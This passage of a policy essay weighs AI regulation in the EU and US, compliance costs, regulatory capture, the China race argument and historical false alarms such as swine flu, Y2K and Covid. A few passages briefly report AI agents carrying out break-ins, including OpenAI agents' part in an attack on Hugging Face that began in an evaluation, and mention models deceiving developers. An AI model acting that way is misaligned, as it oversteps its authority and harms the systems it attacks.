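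The European Union's AI Act was to impose duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, and postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. That argument concerns the burden of unclear rules and doesn't imply that the risks are small. The delay could harm job applicants whom a faulty system wrongly rejects before the duties apply.

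The Act's separate duties for makers of general-purpose models had begun in August 2025. Europe postponed rules about harms that AI already causes while keeping its rules on the most capable models. This is what one would expect if the distraction argument were right. But late standards and worries about competitiveness explain the delay well enough, even if talk of extinction played no part.

### From a state audit law to a White House accord

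Illinois has since passed a law requiring independent audits of frontier developers, a requirement that California dropped. In July 2026, employees of AI companies argued in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", for a slowdown that would apply to their own employers.

The federal government has wavered. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a scheme for examining frontier models before release, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes as voluntary. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes a description of the White House's response to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Both descriptions can be partly right, because a company may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from a government that can hurt it in other ways.

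On 29 September the White House moved towards self-policing. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page accord in which they promised four layers of protection:

- controls on models during training and deployment, for example to stop them from hacking
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board to review the audits and enforce repairs.

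Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the industry accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and that Trump called it "morally binding". The administration evidently feared overregulation more than misconduct, although the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several of the same companies.

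Officials and signatories met again in early December to set dates. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards they audit against are in place.

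Congress may want more regulation now that Democrats have won both houses. In one exit poll from the November election, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the main bills. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require audits and incident reports and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new agency exists. The president can veto either bill.

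Whether state laws survive depends on a few words in the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which threatened laws like the one in Illinois. Lori Trahan, who wrote the bill with Republican Jay Obernolte, has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Obernolte had not accepted the changes when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described the dispute on 1 December.

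### What compliance costs

There is hardly any measured evidence of what frontier AI rules cost, because most are too new. The best-known official figures are forecasts that the European Commission published with its draft of the AI Act in 2021. For a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, it expected the supplier to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, or about 5 to 9 percent of the system's value in total. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, estimated that it would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the study used by the Commission replied that the highest figures were for a firm that did not already meet any of the requirements.

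Those forecasts are older than ChatGPT and concern products such as recruitment software. In 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a reporting rule that is a closer match for frontier developers, but never put it into force. The department expected all companies together to spend about 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork. At $200 an hour, that would cost $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

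Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists similar demands: companies would publish a safety policy, not punish whistleblowers, test whether a model can help to cause mass casualties, and tell the government if it can. The essay calls these "relatively cheap asks", and the Commerce estimate supports this for the paperwork. Neither accounts for the cost of delaying a product. On the assumptions used earlier, a rule that held back one Anthropic model for six weeks could cost the company about $1.9 billion, nearly two thousand times the reporting cost for the whole industry.

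The largest estimate in the American debate comes from a group that favors overriding state AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in 2025 that doing so would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. More than nine-tenths of the estimate is therefore a forecast of economic growth, which is little help in working out what companies spend to comply with state laws.

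Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, makes a more modest argument that doesn't depend on the forecast. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he points out that some state laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do so. Such conflicts cost small companies the most, and some may withdraw from a state. But his example is about online safety, and laws that cover only the largest developers don't apply to small companies.

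### Who gains from the rules

In Paris, Vance suggested that when a giant company asks for safety rules, officials should consider whether the rules would serve the public or the company. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has likewise warned that companies could use safety to build an anti-competitive "moat". We can roughly check this concern against the texts of the rules and the companies' lobbying.

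| Measure | Who must comply | Who escapes | What large companies wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Nearly all startups | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic thought, after amendments, that the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations | Everyone below that line | CCIA wants one national standard |
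| White House accord | Its six signatories, by promise | Everyone else | The signatories accepted it |
| Limits on open-weight models (under discussion) | Companies that publish their models' weights | Companies that only sell access | Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google opposed "premature restrictions"; Anthropic did not join them |
| Tighter chip controls | Chip sellers and foreign data centres | Most American buyers | Anthropic asked for them; Nvidia's chief executive lobbied to sell to China |

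The first two rows are evidence against the simple version of the charge. A company that wanted to crush startups would be unlikely to choose a law that exempts them, and three of the supposed beneficiaries of SB 1047 opposed it. But unless legislators raise the threshold, the exemptions may shrink as computing gets cheaper and smaller companies become able to afford training runs of 10^26 operations. The accord could also affect companies that didn't sign it. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments can come to define reasonable conduct for companies that never made them.

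Capture better describes the last two rows. Anthropic sells access to its models and competes with Chinese models that anyone can download for free. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, 25 companies signed the letter against restricting open models, and Anthropic was conspicuously absent. Anthropic has also urged policymakers to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese developers from copying American models. These policies would weaken its rivals whether or not they made anyone safer. But Anthropic's own measures against copying may cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue.

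Companies can also capture policy by preventing rules. The trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto the state's broad AI law, but he signed it. A weak federal law that cancelled stronger state laws would benefit large developers more than most of the exemptions in the table.

### Whether China would take the lead

Opponents of almost any American rule on AI argue that China would not slow down. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Amodei wants to slow down, but he accepts a version of this argument, that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

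ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, challenged this reasoning in December 2026. It estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones on public releases. The actual gap may be about two months longer, because American companies often delay releasing their best models. The more important estimate is the gap if Chinese developers had no American work to follow, which on past trends should be about 13 months because the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese companies make up about half of that gap by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one.

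ChinaTalk calls the wider effect "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind a leader. Followers also buy older training data cheaply and skip experiments that others have shown to fail. If the leader slows down, followers lose some of this help and slow down too.

The analysis applies this to two policies. In the first, American companies keep developing models but test each one for six more months before releasing it. Chinese companies then also wait six months longer for American models to learn from, so the gap between the two sides' best models may hardly change. In the second, a government limits the computing power that companies may use for research. This reduces the lead, but less than one might expect, because each further step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last.

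The same figures allow a rough calculation for the second policy. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds about 3.25 months to the lead. If American developers used half as much computing power, their lead without drafting would eventually fall from 13 months to 9.75. If drafting still recovers half the gap, the visible lead falls from 6.5 months to about 4.9. If drafting always recovers 6.5 months, the visible lead falls to 3.25. Cutting computing power by three-quarters would leave a visible lead of 3.25 months on the first assumption and none on the second. The first assumption seems more realistic when the gap is small, because drafting cannot put a follower ahead of the leader. If American developers instead halted completely, Chinese developers would presumably draw level within about 6 to 14 months and then continue on their own.

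Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He estimates that the United States has nine times as much computing power as China, and he thinks this matters more than a few months' lead in research. The United States could devote twice as much computing power to research as China does and use the rest for safety, security and ordinary work. He adds that rushing also causes delays, such as OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model, and that a lead is worth little if spies can steal the models.

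There are serious objections:

- **China can concentrate its chips.** CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether one Chinese developer can assemble enough chips for a leading model. China appeared to have enough to match the largest American training runs of the time. CSIS expects this to get harder, since a leading model may need millions of chips by 2030.
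- **The controls may fail.** Rented foreign data centres supply about a fifth of China's AI computing power, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. A rule of 16 November 2026 restricts such rentals, but whether the Commerce Department will enforce it is uncertain. Lau and colleagues report that the department had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then.
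- **China is closest where it matters most.** ChinaTalk itself thinks that Chinese developers have copied most successfully in programming, the skill that AI needs to improve itself. A developer that automated its research first might not need to follow anyone.
- **The key number is soft.** The estimate for distillation is calibrated on scarce evidence, including experiments with one Chinese model. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites a smaller gap of three to six months, which might almost double without distillation.

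American companies are trying to stop distillation, and Anthropic says its measures have cut the data harvested from its models by 90 to 99 percent. If that lasts, the American lead should grow, leaving more time to slow down. But a Chinese industry that learns to manage without American models would also lose less when American companies slow down.

These objections are much stronger against a long halt than against audits or incident reports, which barely delay anything. One Lawfare article calls it a fallacy that the United States cannot regulate AI because China will not. Another explains that companies in China must register their AI models and meet state standards on content and security before they can legally operate. Those standards serve censorship as well as safety, but they show that the Chinese government is willing to burden its own developers.

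For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks anxiety sustains the argument for getting ahead first. When Chinese models are behind, people point to China's electricity, data or engineers, although extra electricity cannot replace missing chips, and 87 of 100 leading Chinese-born researchers who worked in America in 2019 were still there in 2025. Without an agreed figure, the argument can justify putting off regulation forever. Seeking a bigger lead may also make a treaty harder to reach. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the state-run Global Times, Qi (2026) quotes Chinese experts who regard both American camps as trying to contain China.

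### Early rules and late ones

SB 53 shows how an early rule can miss later incidents. It took effect in January 2026, before any of the year's break-ins by AI agents. It requires developers to report a loss of control if somebody is killed or injured, and its clause on models that deceive their developers does not cover behaviour during evaluations. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and began in an evaluation, so it may have fallen outside both provisions. The vetoed SB 1047 defined reportable incidents more broadly, including models acting on their own in ways that raised the risk of a disaster. Its 72-hour reporting deadline might have brought the spring's break-ins to light before July, though lawyers could have argued over whether they met the definition.

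A poor early rule does less damage if legislators can revise it quickly. For this reason, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects to a federal proposal that would override state laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told the panel that Keith reported on. When the standards were late, the EU had to pass a new law to postpone its duties, and that law took effect less than a week before the duties were due to apply.

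The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act is an attempt to avoid both problems. Congress would create the power now, and the Secretary of Commerce would use it only on evidence of an imminent catastrophe. That works if the evidence arrives in time, but it can arrive late. OpenAI discovered its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack a week after the attack had ended.

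## Earlier false alarms and ignored warnings

Both sides of the AI debate cite earlier warnings. People who think concern has gone too far point to the 1976 US swine flu vaccination campaign, the regulation of nuclear power and the year 2000 computer problem. People who fear complacency usually point to the world's failure to prepare for Covid-19.

### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In early 1976 a new influenza virus infected about 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One or two died, and the other cases were mild, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a memoir by an official who led a federal research institute at the time. But the virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. David Sencer, who directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), proposed vaccinating the whole country because, as he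 wrote in a memo, "the Administration can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness" (quoted in Sencer and Millar, 2006, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*).

President Gerald Ford agreed, and Congress approved a $137 million programme. Vaccination began on 1 October and reached about 45 million people in ten weeks. Officials stopped it on 16 December, after Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, seemed to be more common than expected among those vaccinated. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a later review, puts the increase at one additional case per 100,000 people, which would be about 450 cases.

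The 1976 swine flu scare was an unusually clear false alarm because vaccination can't explain why the pandemic never came. About four-fifths of Americans were still unvaccinated, and the virus did not spread among them.

The government later commissioned a study of what had gone wrong, *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), which criticises the officials for deciding more at once than they had to. The decision to manufacture vaccine was urgent, because producers needed fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, but the decision to inject people could have waited. Neustadt and Fineberg argue in the closing chapter, *Reflections*, that Sencer could have stockpiled the vaccine and announced a trigger for using it, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

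According to that chapter, the CDC's advisers had compared four cases, with or without a pandemic and with or without a programme. They saw avoidable harm only in a pandemic without a programme, so they favoured a programme. This is the simplest form of the argument for erring on the side of caution, and it assumes that a false alarm does no harm. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the false alarm had damaged the CDC's reputation, and that people would accuse the agency of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new.

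They guessed that the effect on the general public was small but admitted that nobody had good information. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* quotes a later claim that the episode caused an "enduring public backlash" against flu vaccination.

By a rough calculation, the programme was easier to justify than its reputation suggests. The $137 million would be about $800 million today. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of a fatal side effect at about one in two million, which implies some 22 deaths, or $220 million at $10 million per life. If vaccination would have saved 10,000 lives in a pandemic, worth $100 billion, the programme broke even if a pandemic was about 1 percent likely. But if a stockpile would have saved 9,000 of those people, vaccinating everyone early would have saved only 1,000 more. The side effects alone would then have been a reason to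 wait unless a pandemic was more than about 2 percent likely.

Sencer and his superior refused to state a probability and were proud of it. Sencer and Millar accept that the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate, but they defend it. They say officials feared the virus would spread faster than any vaccination campaign could get going, and they think it is better to overreact when lives are at stake. Sencer lost his job over the programme, so he had reason to defend it.

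### Nuclear power and the fuels burned instead

Opponents of nuclear power warned of accidents, cancer and waste that would remain dangerous for thousands of years. From the 1970s, American regulators demanded more safety equipment and checks. Building reactors became slower and more expensive, and utilities cancelled more than 100 of them. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Germany decided to abandon nuclear power, and it closed its last reactors in 2023.

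The main harm from this caution was air pollution from the coal and gas that people burned instead. Kharecha and Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths since 1971 by replacing fossil fuels, and had caused about 4,900. Lang estimated in 2017 that nuclear power would have prevented up to 9.5 million more deaths if the industry's early progress on cost and construction had continued.

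Studies of particular shutdowns rest on firmer evidence. In a 2019 working paper, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha compared German power plants' actual output with their estimated output had the nuclear shutdowns not happened. They attributed about 1,100 additional deaths a year to the shutdowns, mostly because coal plants ran more. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi found that electricity prices rose in Japan after it stopped its reactors, which led people to use less electricity in cold weather. The researchers estimated that this killed more people than the accident had.

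Lang's figure is much weaker because regulation was only one of the industry's problems. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis. Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that more than half of the rise in the cost of building American nuclear plants between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising labour. Much of nuclear power's good safety record also comes from plants run under strict rules, so the record can't show how many people would have died under looser ones. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no containment building of the kind that Western regulators required.

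The case against closing working reactors is therefore strong, but objections to any particular safety rule need their own argument. The harm also depended on what replaced nuclear power. Similarly, the harm from a rule that delays an AI system depends on what people use in the meantime. Delaying safer self-driving cars leaves people with human drivers, who kill many thousands every year, while delaying the next chatbot mostly leaves people with the current one.

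### The year 2000 problem and the prevention paradox

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Some failed before 2000. In 1997 a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of his tills, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Programmers found other faults by setting test machines' clocks forward. The US Department of Commerce estimated that Americans would spend about $100 billion on repairs.

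The Y2K bug caused very little trouble on 1 January 2000. American intelligence lost data from some spy satellites for a few days. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them a wrong estimate of the risk of Down's syndrome. Some people concluded that the alarm had been foolish, and others that the repairs had worked.

The disagreement is an example of the prevention paradox: a successful precaution removes the evidence that it was needed. (The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose coined the term in 1981 for a different problem, that a measure can help a population greatly while doing little for each person in it.)

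Suppose someone in 1999 thought the Y2K bug was equally likely to be serious or trivial, and that repairs had an 80 percent chance of preventing serious disruption. A quiet New Year should lower their confidence that the bug was serious only from 50 to 44 percent (0.8/1.8). In a country that repaired nothing, a serious bug might leave only a 10 percent chance of a quiet New Year, so the same outcome should lower their confidence to 9 percent (0.1/1.1).

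The places that prepared least for Y2K provide the best evidence of whether the repairs were needed, and it partly supports the sceptics. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that countries and small organisations that fixed systems only after they failed had few serious problems. But those countries often relied less on old computers, and they benefited from corrections that international suppliers made to their own software. Most plausibly, banks and other large users of old systems needed the repairs, while many smaller organisations could have waited.

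People can also use the paradox to defend a useless precaution by claiming that it worked. They need evidence other than the final outcome to tell whether a precaution was useful. Scientists measured the loss of ozone and identified the chemicals responsible, so the ozone layer's later recovery does not make the ban on those chemicals look like a mistake.

Tests that catch an AI model exceeding its authority provide evidence of this kind. But nobody can run a test in which AI causes a global catastrophe, so the prevention paradox is much harder to escape for the worst risks.

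### Warnings of a pandemic

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk* (2019) came out three months before doctors in Wuhan saw the first known cases of Covid-19. The board, which the World Health Organization and the World Bank had set up, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 percent of the world economy. It put the cost of acceptable preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. The World Bank's *Pandemic Preparedness Financing* gives an average of $1.69, based on the cost of filling gaps that evaluations had found in national health systems.

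The board gave no date, but it described the right kind of danger. *No Time to Gamble* (Clark and Sirleaf, 2024) cites an estimate of more than 28 million excess deaths since Covid-19 appeared. Clark and Sirleaf led an international review of the response. Its main report, *COVID-19* (The Independent Panel, 2021), counted at least 11 high-level panels and commissions since 2009 that had recommended better preparation. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations. In 2019, donor countries spent just $374 million of their health aid on preparing for pandemics.

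Indifference was only part of the reason. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, an expert panel proposed a high-level council on health crises. *Resetting international systems for pandemic preparedness and response*, an article in the medical journal BMJ, explains that the council was never created because of fears that it would weaken the WHO. The monitoring board was set up instead. Governments and donors had also made some useful preparations. By June 2019, a new international coalition had raised $750 million to develop vaccines against epidemic diseases.

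The estimated price of preparation rose once the pandemic had begun. Global Citizen reports $5 more per person per year for five years, compared with $11 trillion already spent on the response and another $10 trillion in expected losses. The World Economic Forum's *5 urgent actions to stop future pandemics crushing the global economy* (2020) quotes the board's claim that it would take 500 years to spend as much on preparation as the world was losing. At $5 a year for each of 7.8 billion people, 500 years of preparation would indeed cost $19.5 trillion. But the comparison is fair only if preparation would have prevented the whole loss.

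A better test is how effective preparation must be to justify its cost. If a $21 trillion pandemic happens once a century, the expected loss is $210 billion a year. Spending $1.69 per person a year costs about $13 billion worldwide, which is worthwhile if it prevents 6 percent of the loss. At $5 per person, preparation has to prevent about 19 percent. Both thresholds are low, and counting the deaths separately would lower them further.

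Some evidence suggests that money alone would not have been enough. The Independent Panel found that countries' preparedness scores did not predict how well they handled Covid-19. The United States had the highest overall score on one well-known index. The panel thinks the scores gave too little weight to political leadership, public trust and the ability to act quickly, and it recommends realistic drills to find weaknesses. A government could likewise fund AI safety measures that score well in assessments but fail in an emergency.

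The neglect continued even after the pandemic. In 2024 Clark and Sirleaf wrote that leaders had moved on to more pressing issues, and that poorer countries still needed another $10 billion to $15 billion a year in international funding, although governments had by then agreed to strengthen the international rules on reporting outbreaks. A year later, in *The power to lead for a safer world*, Sirleaf and Clark (2025) were still urging governments to bring a new pandemic agreement into force. A serious AI accident might likewise make governments only slightly more careful, or careful only for a short time.

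### Why counting false alarms misleads

A list of past warnings is rarely a fair sample. After a disaster, investigators look for people who predicted it and often find some, but nobody looks as hard for predictions of disasters that never happened. Collections of ignored warnings therefore make warnings look too reliable. Collections of foolish panics have the opposite bias, because they leave out warnings that came true and often include warnings about dangers that someone averted. Both omit the many warnings, right and wrong, that everyone has forgotten.

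People can disagree even about whether a warning was a false alarm. After the influenza pandemic of 2009, two Canadian doctors called the response overblown. Inside Story reports that they complained that the WHO no longer required a pandemic virus to be completely new and to cause severe disease. The pandemic was milder than many had feared, but researchers later estimated that the virus killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year.

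The invented record below covers 120 warnings, including the forgotten ones.

| Who believed the warning | Disaster followed | Danger real but averted | No danger | Share that looked false afterwards | Share that really were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few specialists | 3 | 2 | 95 | 97% | 95% |
| Many specialists | 4 | 8 | 8 | 80% | 40% |
| All warnings | 7 | 10 | 103 | 94% | 86% |

In this example, someone who counts every warning that wasn't followed by harm as false will conclude that 94 percent of warnings are false. For a new warning that many specialists share, the right figure is 40 percent. More than half of the difference comes from comparing the warning with ones that lacked such support, and the rest comes from treating dangers that were averted as if they had never existed. The correction could be small with other numbers, and nobody has compiled a real record of this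 kind.

A high rate of false alarms does not justify ignoring new warnings. In this example, 14 percent of warnings are true, and many small precautions are worth taking at a much lower probability than that.

### Whether AI is another technology panic

GZERO Media places the fear of AI in a long line of panics. Scribes attacked early printing presses, newspapers worried that radio would keep children up late, and people feared that television would rot their brains. The investor Sarah Guo went further in 2024 and suggested that people had once expected trains and electricity to end the world.

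Some Victorian doctors suspected that the speed and vibration of trains could injure the brain, and newspapers printed stories of passengers who had gone mad on the railway. These fears were mistaken, though there is no sign that anyone seriously argued that trains could cause human extinction. Other warnings were correct but ignored. For years British railway inspectors urged companies to fit better brakes and keep trains safely apart. Parliament made this compulsory in 1889, after a runaway excursion train near Armagh in Ireland led to a collision that killed 80 people.

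The doctors' mistake still shows that respected experts can share an unfounded fear and that newspapers can spread it. It weakens any argument for concern that relies only on how many AI researchers are worried. But it gives little reason to think the worried researchers are wrong, since their arguments have almost nothing in common with the doctors' theories about vibrating carriages.

Better comparisons come from physics, where people have considered whether an experiment could destroy the world. During the Second World War, American physicists asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it could not. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started up in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing more energetic collisions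 for billions of years, and specialists overwhelmingly agreed that the machine was safe. No similar calculation exists for advanced AI, and AI specialists disagree about how dangerous it is.

AI has had false alarms too, such as OpenAI's fears about releasing GPT-2. In 2023 some campaigners proposed strict controls on models trained with as few as 10^23 operations, a level that freely downloadable models had already passed. Those models caused no catastrophe. Proposing controls is not the same as predicting disaster, but such a low threshold makes later, better-founded proposals easier to dismiss. It is too early to tell whether many of the best-known warnings were wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said in 2023 that AI might surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043.

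### Why the past says little about extinction

No precedent can show directly how likely extinction is, because people can only look back on a history in which it did not happen. If the inhabitants of 1,000 planets each invented ten technologies, and each technology had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone on its planet, about 349 planets would survive all ten. The survivors would see ten harmless inventions, just as they would if the technologies had carried no risk. Philosophers disagree about whether being alive to ask the question is some evidence of safety.

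Tegmark and Bostrom found a way around part of the problem in 2005. If natural disasters often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, because few later planets would survive long enough to produce observers. The Earth formed fairly late, and from this Tegmark and Bostrom calculated that such disasters happen less than about once in a billion years. The result covers only natural disasters and experiments that repeat what nature already does, like the collisions in Geneva, so it puts no limit on the danger from a new technology. Smaller accidents and near misses are more useful for judging that danger, because people survive them and can study what went wrong.
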